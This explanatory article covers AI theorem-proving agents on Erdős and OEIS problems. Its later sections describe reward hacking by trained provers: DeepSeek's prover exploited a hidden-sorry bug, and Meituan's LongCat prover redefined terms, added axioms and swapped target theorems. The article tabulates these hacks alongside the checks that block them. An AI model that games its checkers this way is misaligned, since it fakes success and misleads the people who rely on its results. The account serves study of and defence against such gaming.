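Each conversation is called an episode. The next episode sees only the file, so the comments in it serve as the agent's memory. Several copies of the agent run in parallel without sharing anything, and they all stop when one finds a proof. To encourage the model, the prompt includes the story of George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.

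In addition to running this loop, the full agent can send unproved steps to AlphaProof, and its copies share a population of unfinished proofs, called sketches, which evolve as programs do in AlphaEvolve.

### From sorry to a proof of Erdős #125

In Erdős #125, A is the set of numbers with only 0s and 1s in base 3, and B is its counterpart in base 4. Whether A + B has positive lower density had been an open question since 1996. Without its namespaces and editing markers, the agent's task looked roughly like this:

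```lean
theorem target :
    answer(default) ↔
      0 < ({x : ℕ | (Nat.digits 3 x).toFinset ⊆ {0, 1}} +
           {x : ℕ | (Nat.digits 4 x).toFinset ⊆ {0, 1}}).lowerDensity := by
  sorry
```

The agent can add lemmas before the theorem, but within the theorem it can change only `default` and `sorry`. It proves the conjecture by replacing `default` with True and proving the resulting equivalence, or disproves it by doing the same with False. The editable value can also be something other than a truth value. In a problem about an optimization algorithm, the team left the schedule of step sizes open, and the agent found a new schedule and proved that the algorithm's error shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps.

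Tsoukalas and colleagues reproduce an episode on problem #125. The sketch in the prompt had the answer set to True and a sorry in place of the proof that the density is positive. After five minutes of reasoning, Gemini changed the answer to False and wrote a new outline with four lemmas. Within ten minutes, AlphaProof proved the three lemmas that gave simple bounds. It failed to prove the fourth, that the lower density is zero, which contained the whole problem.

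Gemini then split that lemma into three. The first is that some power of 3 lies close to some power of 4, the second describes the gaps in A + B where this happens, and the third is that zero density follows from the first two. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved all six lemmas in under three minutes.

The gaps come from powers of 3 and 4 that are fairly close, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. A member of A below 243 has at most five base-3 digits, so it is at most 121, which is 11111 in base 3. A member of B below 243 has at most four base-4 digits, so it is at most 85. Their sum is at most 206, so A + B contains none of the numbers from 207 to 242.

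The proof finds such gaps at larger and larger scales. Take a in A and b in B, and separate their last digits by writing a = 3ᵏa′ + r and b = 4ᵐb′ + s. Then a′ is also in A, b′ is in B, and

**a + b = 3ᵏ(a′ + b′) + c, where c = (4ᵐ − 3ᵏ)b′ + r + s**.

Since r has only 0s and 1s in base 3, and s has only 0s and 1s in base 4, r is less than half of 3ᵏ and s is less than a third of 4ᵐ. Suppose 4ᵐ is slightly larger than 3ᵏ. For sums below 3ᵏN, b′ is less than N, so if the two powers are close enough, the first term of c is negligible and c is less than about 5/6 of 3ᵏ. Each sum below 3ᵏN therefore comes from a member of A + B below N and one of about (5/6)·3ᵏ values of c. So the fraction of numbers up to 3ᵏN that are in A + B is at most about 5/6 of the fraction up to N.

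The ratio of a power of 3 to a power of 4 can be made arbitrarily close to 1 because log 4 / log 3 is irrational, so the step can be repeated forever. The written version of the agent's proof uses only a factor of 0.99 per step, which is enough because the powers of 0.99 tend to 0. The argument does not settle whether the upper density is positive.

### Rating unfinished proofs

Evolutionary search needs a way to tell which candidates are better. AlphaEvolve can keep a cap set of 500 points and drop one of 480, but proof sketches all score 0 until one scores 1, which ends the search. Selecting parents by this score would be the same as selecting them at random.

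Counting the remaining gaps doesn't help much. Here is a sketch for Goldbach's conjecture with a single sorry:

```lean
lemma exists_prime_complement (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ (n - p).Prime := by
  sorry

theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n := by
  obtain ⟨p, hp, hq⟩ := exists_prime_complement n h he
  exact ⟨p, n - p, hp, hq, by have := hq.pos; omega⟩
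```

A proof attempt can correctly derive Goldbach's conjecture from an unproved lemma that only restates the conjecture. A sketch with ten routine gaps might be much closer to a proof.

Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore use a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, as a critic. It ranks seven sketches at a time by plausibility, clarity and novelty. They instruct it to accept gaps in routine steps but not in the central idea, and to prefer a sketch with routine gaps over a more complete one whose strategy won't lead to a proof. They also tell it not to assume a sketch is bad just because AlphaProof failed to finish it.

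The agent turns these rankings into Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. Each sketch has an estimated strength λ, and the model assumes that sketch s ranks above sketch t with probability λₛ / (λₛ + λₜ). The rating is

**Elo = 1200 + 400 log₁₀ λ**.

In the #125 example, the three earlier sketches in the prompt were rated 1480, 1505 and 1520. A 40-point lead means the critic would prefer the highest-rated sketch to the lowest about 56% of the time, so the ratings hardly separated the three.

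To choose what to work on next, the agent takes the 64 highest-rated sketches and picks the one with the largest value of

**q + 0.2 · √V / (v + 1)**,

where q is the rating rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, v is the number of times the agent has already chosen this sketch, and V is the total for all 64. When V is 100, an untried sketch gets a bonus of 2 and one that the agent has chosen nine times gets 0.2. The agent therefore tries every sketch in the top group before it concentrates on the favourites. The prompt for the next episode includes the chosen sketch, feedback from two others, and sometimes an instruction such as to combine earlier ideas or to try something completely new.

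AlphaProof gives more objective feedback. It runs a short tree search of up to 400 simulations on each gap, without the compute-intensive training on variants, and returns a proof, a disproof or a failure. A disproof is useful because it shows that the sketch depends on a false lemma. The agent stores each proof and disproof so it can reuse the result if another sketch has exactly the same gap.

The critic does not determine whether a proof is correct. If it rates a hopeless sketch highly, the search wastes time, but the sketch still counts as a solution only after every `sorry` has been replaced with a proof and the result passes SafeVerify.

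### Nine statements from seven problems

The full agent attempted all 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems in Formal Conjectures in early February 2026, with up to 3,000 episodes for each. It settled nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, not counting the 344 it failed to settle. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding the tractable problems took a significant amount of computing.

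One of the nine has a proof that fits in a paragraph. The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N such that every colouring of the numbers from 1 to N in red and blue contains k equally spaced numbers of the same colour. In 1981 Erdős asked whether W(k + 1) − W(k) tends to infinity. The agent proved that the difference is at least k.

The proof starts with a colouring of the numbers up to W(k) − 1 that has no k equally spaced numbers of one colour. It extends this colouring to k more numbers, one at a time, avoiding k + 1 equally spaced numbers of one colour. This can fail at a number x only if x would extend both a red run of k numbers with spacing r and a blue run of k numbers with spacing s. Each run must include one of the newly coloured numbers, so r and s are both less than k. But then x − rs is in both runs, because it is s steps back along the red run and r steps back along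 the blue run. This is impossible because a number can't be both colours.

"Nine Erdős problems" would overstate the result, because the nine statements include separate parts and variants of the same problems. Adamczewski and Bloom trace them to seven problems and count four as unambiguously resolved:

| Problem | What the agent settled | Status |
|---|---|---|
| #125, #152, #846 | The problem itself | Resolved |
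| #26 | A weaker conjecture by Tenenbaum, which the agent disproved | Resolved, since this is a stronger result |
| #741 | Both parts, with "density" in part (i) read as upper density | Marked as solved, but the lower-density version is open |
| #12 | Two of three parts | Open |
| #138 | The question above about W(k + 1) − W(k) | Open |

The number of newly solved problems may be lower than four, because Tsoukalas and colleagues write that a simple counterexample by Ruzsa had already resolved Erdős's own version of #26.

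### How much the extra parts helped

The team then tested four versions of the agent on the same nine statements: the basic loop, the loop with AlphaProof, the loop with evolution, and the full agent with both. The basic loop solved all nine. The full agent was two to five times cheaper than the basic loop on #125 and #138, but cost about twice as much on most of the others. These figures exclude AlphaProof's cost of about $60 per problem, but Tsoukalas and colleagues say that including it would not change the outcome.

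The strength of the language model mattered more. The basic loop solved none of the nine problems with Gemini 3.0 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, even with 100 copies running for up to 24 hours. AlphaProof alone also solved none, using about 64 TPU-hours per problem. The team chose the elaborate design because simple loops with earlier models had done poorly on competition problems, and expects the design's remaining advantage to shrink as models improve.

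The comparison covers only the nine statements that the full agent had already solved. To find any that only the basic loop would have solved, someone would have to run it on the other 344.

### A simpler agent on the OEIS conjectures

The same team translated 492 conjectures about integer sequences into Lean, and the full AlphaProof Nexus agent settled 44 of them, or 9%. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) used the same statements for a larger test of simple agents. It gave general language models a command line, a text editor, a tool that reports the remaining budget, and access to Lean, Mathlib, Python and SageMath, a computer algebra system.

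With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147, or 30%. GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. When Adamczewski rechecked the Opus results with Comparator, the total fell to 144. On a random sample of 100 conjectures, with the limit raised to $200, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol 43%.

Some of these results rest on heavy computation. Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured an upper bound, for every n, on how many terms of the form 2ᵏ − k it takes to produce every possible remainder on division by n. According to a language model's summary of the accepted Lean proof, the bound fails at n = 550,172, where it is at most 17,135,926 but at least 17,135,927 terms are needed. The disproof cost $56. Others are more theoretical. For $86, a model used Gauss sums and Dirichlet L-series to prove that the remainders of 1², 2², …, n² on division by n never add up to more than (n²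 − 1)/2.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out two and three months after the Gemini model in AlphaProof Nexus, so the gap between 44 and 147 reflects better models as well as a different design. Adamczewski's own comparisons keep the model the same, so they are more informative about the design. Neither a more elaborate agent, with subagents and a persistent memory, nor an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers improved the results on the sample of 100. He suggests that it may be best to give a model simple tools and let it decide how to use them.

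Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts cost $10 each on average, but that figure leaves out the failed ones. If all 345 failed attempts used their full $50 budget, the whole run cost about $18,700, or $127 per resolved conjecture. Larger budgets bring diminishing returns, since each tenfold increase in spending adds about ten percentage points to the success rate.

These conjectures are also a fairly easy test. The AlphaProof Nexus team asked Gemini to pick ones that were interesting but not famous. Sun alone proposed 37% of them, and for 47% the sequence's OEIS entry lists no links or references. Most have probably had little attention from mathematicians, and some of the Lean statements are probably wrong.

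### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom built their benchmark to test AI on harder problems under controlled conditions. Companies announce their successes but rarely say how many problems they tried, what they spent or how much mathematicians helped. Bloom picked the most difficult and interesting of the 652 open problems on his website. A problem qualified only if a person's solution to it would be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

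The result was 68 conjectures from 65 problems. One problem asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so this problem became three conjectures. Fifty of the Lean statements came from Formal Conjectures. An AI system wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time, without internet access or human help.

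Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 1, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, resolving two of the 68 conjectures, #74 for $218 and #126 for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

This is close to AlphaProof Nexus's success rate of 9 in 353, but the two figures aren't comparable. Formal Conjectures contained whatever its contributors had chosen to formalize, including easy variants, whereas Bloom had picked the problems he thought hardest.

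At $300 for each of 68 attempts, the benchmark run would cost $20,400, or about $10,000 for each of the two resolutions. The actual run cost more. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom estimated its spending from GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit actually cost between $545 and $572. Astra also disproved #1 for $405, but they left that result out of the score because it was over the limit. At actual prices, the run cost roughly $12,000 for each of the three resolutions.

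They also made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five conjectures:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

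The total cost was over $220,000, or about $44,000 per resolution. Much of the money was spent on 172 completed but unsuccessful attempts at 56 other conjectures. The $44,000 figure is no better than the $10,000 figure as an estimate of the cost per resolution, because the extra attempts followed no fixed plan and some repeated problems that Astra had already solved.

Problem #1 dates from 1931. Erdős considered sets of n whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, …, 2ⁿ⁻¹. He conjectured that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture.

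Its proof of #548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is short. The conjecture is that a graph with n vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k vertices. For every possible order of the vertices, the proof counts the edges at the first vertex. These counts add up to 2m(n − 1)!, where m is the number of edges, because each edge is counted once for every order that starts at either of its ends. Induction shows that if some tree with k vertices is missing from the graph, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Dividing by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a graph with more edges contains every tree with k vertices.

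Epoch AI's benchmark page, last updated on October 29, 2026, now lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. Many of the solutions come from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. These don't count towards any model's score because they were produced outside the benchmark, without its fixed budget of one attempt at $300. But they show that the 3% result was specific to one budget and one point in time, and that the problems were more attainable than the September results suggested.

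### How failed attempts fail

Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated sketches from a random sample of the problems their full agent could not solve. In many of them, the agent had moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the target slightly differently, as in the Goldbach sketch above. This continued after they added an explicit instruction against it.

Other sketches relied on lemmas that the agent described as known results from the literature, but the team looked for these results and found that they did not exist. A referee who trusts a false citation in an ordinary paper can miss the error, but Lean requires a cited theorem to be in the library or come with a proof. The invented lemmas therefore remained marked `sorry`, and the sketches never counted as solutions.

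Both faults also show that a high rating from the critic was poor evidence that a proof was nearly complete. The critic was instructed to reject sketches that leave out the central idea, yet it had rated these sketches highest. Its ratings may still have been better than choosing at random, and the full agent did save money on #125 and #138.

A sketch can still be useful to a mathematician, who can go straight to the unproved lemmas because Lean has checked everything else. The team's collaborators reported that such sketches helped them better understand problems the agent failed to solve, including a version of the graph reconstruction conjecture, which concerns whether a graph can be recovered from the smaller graphs formed by deleting a single vertex.

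### The fields that Mathlib covers

AlphaProof Nexus has succeeded mostly in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization. Tsoukalas and colleagues say this is because Mathlib is well developed in these areas and the problems often break up into manageable steps.

The choice of test problems biases the results in the same direction. These tests can include only problems that can be stated with Mathlib's definitions or a few short additions. That favours questions about whole numbers and finite graphs, which are also the subjects of many of Erdős's problems. Success rates on these benchmarks, high or low, are weak evidence about fields whose problems nobody has formalized.

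The full agent also had some success in algebraic geometry, where it tried eight problems, four of them open, and solved two of the open ones. One of the two had been open for about fifteen years and concerned whether certain sequences of whole numbers are log-concave, meaning that the square of each term is at least the product of its two neighbours. The proof was a detailed case analysis of inequalities.

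A problem that is easy to state may need theorems that Mathlib lacks. An OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture (#90), about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart, with an 18-page proof in ordinary mathematical language. According to Epoch AI, a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument depends on a deep result that Mathlib did not contain. A model that found the same argument during a FrontierMath Erdős attempt would have had to prove that result too, within its $300 budget, to score anything.

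## What trained provers did when the reward had gaps

When a prover can't find a proof, it can earn the reward by submitting a file that the checking program accepts by mistake. A prover makes so many attempts in training that it may well write such a file by chance, and training then reinforces the file as it would a proof. Because training changes the prover's weights, the prover can learn a trick on one statement and use it on thousands of others. AlphaEvolve exploited lenient evaluators in a similar way, but its language model did not change.

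### Why training finds the gaps

A false success is a file that gets a reward of 1 without proving the target theorem. Group-relative training uses only the rewards, so it treats false successes and proofs alike. It reinforces rare successes more strongly than common ones, so false successes are reinforced most on hard statements, where the model finds no genuine proofs.

The trick can then spread quickly. In an invented example, a prover uses it in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, and each training step raises the odds of using it by 20%. The prover uses it in about 9% of attempts after 25 steps, half after 38, and 92% after 51. Someone watching the pass rate would see little change at first and then a steep rise.

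A prover can learn to exploit gaps in the reward without intending to deceive. The training update depends only on the text of each attempt and its reward, so it is the same whether or not the model represents a difference between a proof and a false success.

### Errors that Lean did not report

In April 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a prover in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that the larger model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems in Lean. To their surprise, the smaller model solved 13 problems that the larger one had not. Its proofs often used functions meant for the sizes of infinite sets, though the problems were about finite ones. Ren and colleagues presented this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning".

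Readers on the Lean community's forum found the problem within a day of the release, in a discussion called *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025). Wang Jingting pointed out that the two PutnamBench proofs in the paper's appendix didn't seem to prove anything non-trivial. Jason Rute noticed that one proof ignored most of the problem's assumptions. Pietro Monticone then ran both in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, and confirmed that they were incomplete. InfoQ (2025) reported that Elliot Glazer, the lead mathematician at Epoch AI, had publicly raised similar concerns.

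The false proofs relied on `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a lemma to fit the current goal. If no lemma finishes the goal, the tactic lists partial suggestions and fills the gap with a hidden `sorry`, so that a person can carry on with the rest of the file. Lean should then warn that the proof is incomplete. Zhu (2025) reports in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors* that when the theorem also contained a certain other error, Lean 4.9.0 dropped both this warning and the message for that error. DeepSeek's checking program evidently treated the lack of messages as success.

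The kernel had not accepted a false proof. Lean had stopped processing the theorem before adding it to the environment, its record of accepted definitions and theorems, so no later proof could use it. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, therefore called the fault a user-interface bug rather than a soundness bug. Lean 4.13 fixed it, and the developers repaired a related case in May 2025.

Zhu traced three wrong solutions to the fault. Forum members had also found three, the two in the appendix and one in the validation half of MiniF2F. They found no other use of the tactic in DeepSeek's released MiniF2F proofs, so that benchmark's results were largely sound. They could not count the false PutnamBench solutions because DeepSeek had not yet released those proofs. Later work cites a result of 7.1% for the larger model, which corresponds to 47 problems instead of 49. It also cites DeepSeek's technical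 report when describing the exploit, so the company seems to have corrected its account of the smaller model's "skill".

A simple check that the target theorem was in Lean's environment after compilation would have caught the false proofs. A program for grading students' homework already did this. When Morrison and the program's developer, Rob Lewis, tried it on an example of the fault in Lean 4.9.0, it reported that the theorem was missing. Two other common checks missed the fault. Lean's build command reported success, and lean4checker, which reruns the kernel on a compiled file, also passed it, presumably because the file contained no theorem to check.

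Rute (2025) recommended building the file and then listing the axioms that each theorem uses. That would have worked in Lean 4.9.0, but the forum discussion also revealed a bug in the listing command. A test version of Lean 4.19 reported that a similar missing theorem used no axioms.

Rute expected a prover that had found the trick to use it far more often, since the trick seemed able to solve anything. Another forum member suggested that DeepSeek had not trained the model long enough. The trick also worked only in proofs that contained the other error, which may have slowed its spread.

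### LongCat-Flash-Prover

A prover from the Chinese technology company Meituan came to use such tricks in most of its accepted proofs. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the prover, a 560-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning. At first, the reward required the submitted file to compile in Lean without unproved steps, and the target theorem's definition to match the original. The model could edit everything else in the file, and it needed some of this freedom because long proofs often depend on extra lemmas and definitions.

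But a theorem's meaning depends on the text around it. One of the team's examples concerns a non-empty set S of positive whole numbers. Whenever n is in S, every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ is also in S, and the problem is to show that S contains every positive whole number. If the file first redefines "divides" so that every number divides every other, the theorem's text stays the same but the problem becomes trivial, because every positive whole number now counts as a divisor and must be in S.

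Around step 80 of training, the share of attempts that passed rose explosively. The team investigated and found that the model was exploiting the freedom to edit the surrounding file. They sorted its methods into nine classes, which fall into six groups:

| What the submitted file did | Number of classes | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the target with a trivial theorem of the same name | 1 | Compare the statement with the original |
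| Made Lean stop reading before the target | 1 | Confirm that the target is in Lean's environment |
| Added unproved assumptions, as axioms or as variables for the whole file | 2 | Permit only the standard axioms, and compare all the theorem's hypotheses |
| Changed how Lean interprets notation or commands | 1 | Reject such changes |
| Switched off Lean's safety checks for some definitions | 1 | Reject the markers that do this |
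| Changed the meaning of a term in the statement | 3 | Compare every definition that the statement uses |

To repair the reward, the team wrote a program that converts the original problem and the submission into syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code, then compares the trees and rejects files that contain any of these methods. The team resumed training from step 80 with the new reward. They plotted the training pass rates with and without hacking and concluded from the curves that the repair suppressed the cheating.

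A lower pass rate would not show this on its own, since a stricter reward can lower the pass rate even if the model's behaviour stays the same. The team's other comparison is more informative. They had the hacking model, from step 100, and the repaired model, from step 96, write proofs for 1,024 training cases. They then applied the checks one after another:

| Checks passed | Hacking model | Repaired model |
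|---|---|---|
| File compiles with no unproved steps | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Target theorem also unchanged | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Syntax trees also pass | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The hacking model had 999 apparent successes under the original reward, compared with 702 for the other model. But 713 of those 999 (71%) failed the syntax-tree check, so it had only 286 successes under the repaired reward, compared with 499 for the other model.

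The repaired model still cheated sometimes. Of its 702 files that passed the original checks, 203 (29%) failed the new one, though some of these may be honest proofs that the strict comparison rejected. The model may have learned some of the tricks before step 80, and 16 more steps may have been too few to remove them. The team gives no results for the model at step 80, so it's unclear whether the hacking model lost any real ability or merely failed to use it.

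A hacked reward also gives the prover little to learn from. If each attempt independently passes with probability 97.6%, all eight attempts in a group pass about 82% of the time, and training then reinforces none of them, even genuine proofs.

The same model also translates ordinary problems into Lean, where the team still relies on a check that could have similar gaps. Two language models vote on whether each translation matches the original problem. The prover can use this check to revise its translation before submitting it, and the team then measures the result with the same kind of check. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* reports success rates of 97% to 100% on seven benchmarks, with up to eight attempts per problem. There is no evidence of cheating here, but these scores don't show whether the translations are faithful or merely pass the check. Rute and Zhu (2025) discuss a related case in which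 DeepSeek's prover apparently proved a misstated MiniF2F problem by exploiting the error in the statement.

### An audit of the axioms

DeepSeek's smaller prover continued to produce false successes in later studies. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) tested a tree-search method with three existing provers on four benchmarks, without further training. For every proof that compiled, Vamshi and Yang used Lean to list the axioms the theorem depended on, and they removed the proof from their results if the list included `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`.

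All the false successes came from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model on PutnamBench:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

Going from 32 to 128 independent attempts seemed to solve five more problems, but only one of the five remained after the audit. Tree search still solved more problems than independent attempts, though its lead at 128 attempts fell from 26 problems to 15.

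Tree search also produced more false successes than independent attempts. Its reward counted every file that compiled and passed a scan for `sorry`, which may have steered the search towards the trick. Vamshi and Yang don't claim that this happened, and they think the search more likely amplified an existing tendency than created a new one. The other two provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover, had no proofs removed.

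Vamshi and Yang attribute the false successes to the behaviour first seen in Lean 4.9.0, but the cause may be different. They used version 4.15.0, and when Morrison tested a similar false proof in that version, Lean did warn that the proof used `sorry`. Perhaps the scan only looked for the word "sorry" in the submitted text, where a hidden placeholder doesn't appear. In that case the gap was in the checking program, and anyone using a newer version of Lean could still be affected.

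Vamshi and Yang's kernel-level auditing tests only for missing proofs and unwanted axioms. A file that redefines "divides" could pass, because its theorem has a valid proof under the new definition. The audited numbers are therefore upper limits on how many problems the provers solved.

### Training against deliberately faulty verifiers

In these cases, nobody knew during training how many of the rewarded proofs were genuine. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured the equivalent figure throughout training in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, though their task was not theorem proving. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to explain why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool involved, the user's role and any previous violations. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work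 out exactly which ones were responsible for each decision.

The exact score combines precision, the share of cited features that mattered, with recall, the share of a complete reason that the explanation includes. It also penalizes excessive length and wrong decisions. The team built seven types of faulty verifier and used each as the training reward for 150 steps, while the exact verifier scored every output without affecting training. Here are the main results on policies that the model had not trained on, where its exact score started at 0.731:

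| What the training reward measured | Final score on that reward | Final exact score |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score (average of two runs) | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Recall, with no penalty for irrelevant features | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Whether the stated decision is correct | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The model learned to pad its explanations under the second and third rewards. Suppose that three features determine a decision and the model cites those three and five others. The eight features together still determine the decision, so the second reward gives full marks. But precision is only 3/8 and recall is 1, so the exact score, before any penalties, is 2 × (3/8) / (3/8 + 1), or about 0.55.

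With the fourth reward, the model learned almost nothing. It nearly always stated the right decision from the start, so every output in a group got the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal. Not every fault was harmful. A verifier that couldn't distinguish some related features still raised the exact score to between 0.81 and 0.84, and using a language model as the judge did no measurable harm.

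The second reward did worse than the exact reward in all ten replication runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The damage varied between setups, so these figures can't predict how much a similar fault would harm a prover. But a reward that accepts every valid Lean proof and some false ones errs in the same direction as the two rewards that led to padding.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues also measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two sample explanations. For the second reward, this happened in 21% of comparisons. A team that trains provers could similarly run its reward program on a collection of known false proofs, including examples of all nine LongCat classes. This would have exposed the gaps in LongCat's original reward, though it would not reveal new tricks.

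DeepSeek's and Meituan's rewards depended on both Lean's kernel and the programs around it, and those programs were not exact. Arunkumar and colleagues describe verifiers in mathematics and code as exact, unlike those for most other tasks, and that may be true of the kernel.

### Warning signs in training data

A sudden rise in the pass rate is the most visible sign that a prover is exploiting a gap, and it led Meituan's team to the problem. The rise can also have an innocent cause, such as the prover learning a useful tactic, so the next step is to read some of the newly successful proofs. The prover may be exploiting a gap even if the pass rate rises slowly. In the invented example above, the trick reaches 9% of attempts before the curve looks unusual.

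Very short proofs of hard statements are also worth checking, because redefining a term or adding a false assumption can reduce the proof of a competition problem to a line or two. A penalty for each step, like AlphaProof's, would make such shortcuts even more rewarding. A short proof may also be a valid proof of a misstated problem, in which case the statement needs correcting rather than the reward.

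Checking length doesn't catch every false proof, though. Vamshi and Yang reproduce one of about 60 lines, with a base case and an inductive step laid out in the usual way. It was missing only the step that contained the real difficulty. Checking whether a proof uses the theorem's assumptions, as Rute did with DeepSeek's example, can reveal more. Another clue in that case was that a small model solved problems a much larger one could not, often with the same odd technique.

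Disagreement between checks is the most direct evidence. Running the strictest check on a random sample of accepted proofs is enough to find a common trick. If 10% of accepted proofs are false and the strictest check detects them, a sample of 30 will include at least one about 96% of the time. A trick that appears in 1 of every 1,000 accepted proofs would need a sample of about 3,000 for a similar chance.

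The stricter check is most useful as a monitor if it is kept out of the reward, because training favours files that pass whatever checks the reward includes. In Meituan's comparison, the original reward included a check that the target theorem was unchanged, and this check rejected only 4 of the hacking model's 1,003 compiled files. The syntax-tree check, which was not part of that model's reward, rejected 713 of the remaining 999.

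## Making the checker hard to fool

DeepSeek's and Meituan's provers earned false rewards through gaps in the programs around Lean's kernel. Comparator, the Lean developers' tool for checking untrusted proofs, closes most of those gaps. According to its documentation, they wrote it for a series of AI mathematics competitions.

When the proof is checked separately, the user has to trust only the formal statement and the checker, even if the prover has cheated before. In FrontierMath Erdős, for example, each model can run any command in its container, so it could alter its copy of Mathlib, the statement or Lean itself. Adamczewski and Bloom allow this because only the text of the proof leaves that container. A second container, with a clean copy of Lean and no network access, then checks the proof.

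### The checks that Comparator runs

Comparator takes two files. The user writes the challenge, which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. The prover writes the solution, which should contain the same theorem with a proof. A settings file lists the theorems to compare and the axioms that a proof may use.

Suppose the challenge is to prove that an odd perfect number exists, which is an open problem. A number is perfect if its proper divisors add up to it, as with 6 = 1 + 2 + 3.

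```lean
def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  0 < n ∧ ∑ d ∈ n.properDivisors, d = n

theorem odd_perfect : ∃ n : ℕ, Odd n ∧ IsPerfect n := by
  sorry
```

A prover could submit this:

```lean
def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop := n = n

theorem odd_perfect : ∃ n : ℕ, Odd n ∧ IsPerfect n :=
  ⟨1, odd_one, rfl⟩
```

As in Meituan's example of redefining "divides", the theorem reads the same as before but is now trivial.

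Comparator starts by compiling both files in a sandbox, to stop a malicious file from tampering with the trusted statement or the verdict. The sandbox lets the compiler read the disk but write to almost nothing except the project's build folder, and Comparator decides the verdict outside it. A separate program then exports the statements and proofs as plain data, so that Comparator can avoid loading Lean's compiled files. Lean copies those files straight into memory, where a doctored one could attack the checking program.

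Comparator then looks for the target theorem in the exported data and checks whether its statement is identical to the one in the challenge. This stops a submission that proves an easier theorem under the same name, or leaves the theorem out, as DeepSeek's false proofs did. The comparison uses Lean's internal form of the statement, so changing how Lean reads a symbol doesn't help the prover.

The definitions that the statement uses must also match. In the example, Comparator would find two different versions of `IsPerfect` and reject the file. It checks every definition the statement depends on, directly or indirectly, so the prover can't redefine "proper divisor" or "odd" instead. The comparison always includes the basic definitions that the kernel treats specially.

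The next check goes through everything the proof depends on and rejects any axiom that the settings don't permit. This stops axioms that assume the result and hidden uses of `sorry`. It also stops native evaluation, in which Lean compiles a calculation to machine code, runs it and accepts the answer without a proof. Native evaluation is much faster than calculating in the kernel, but a compiler bug can make Lean accept a false theorem.

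Such a bug came to light in September 2026. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a low-level string function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition on extreme inputs. The company's researchers, who were testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6, used the resulting contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean's editor marked the theorem as proved. The kernel was not at fault. The proof's list of axioms included an extra one for the native calculation, so a check that permits only the three standard axioms would have rejected it. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days.

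After checking the axioms, Comparator replays the whole submission through the kernel, so no theorem is accepted without a kernel check. Otherwise, a theorem could skip the check, because Lean has a debugging option that turns kernel checking off, and a program inside a Lean file can add a theorem to the environment directly. The replay also catches badly formed proofs produced by faulty tactics.

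As an optional last check, Comparator can pass the exported proof to nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. This catches an invalid proof that Lean's own kernel accepts because of a bug, unless nanoda accepts it too.

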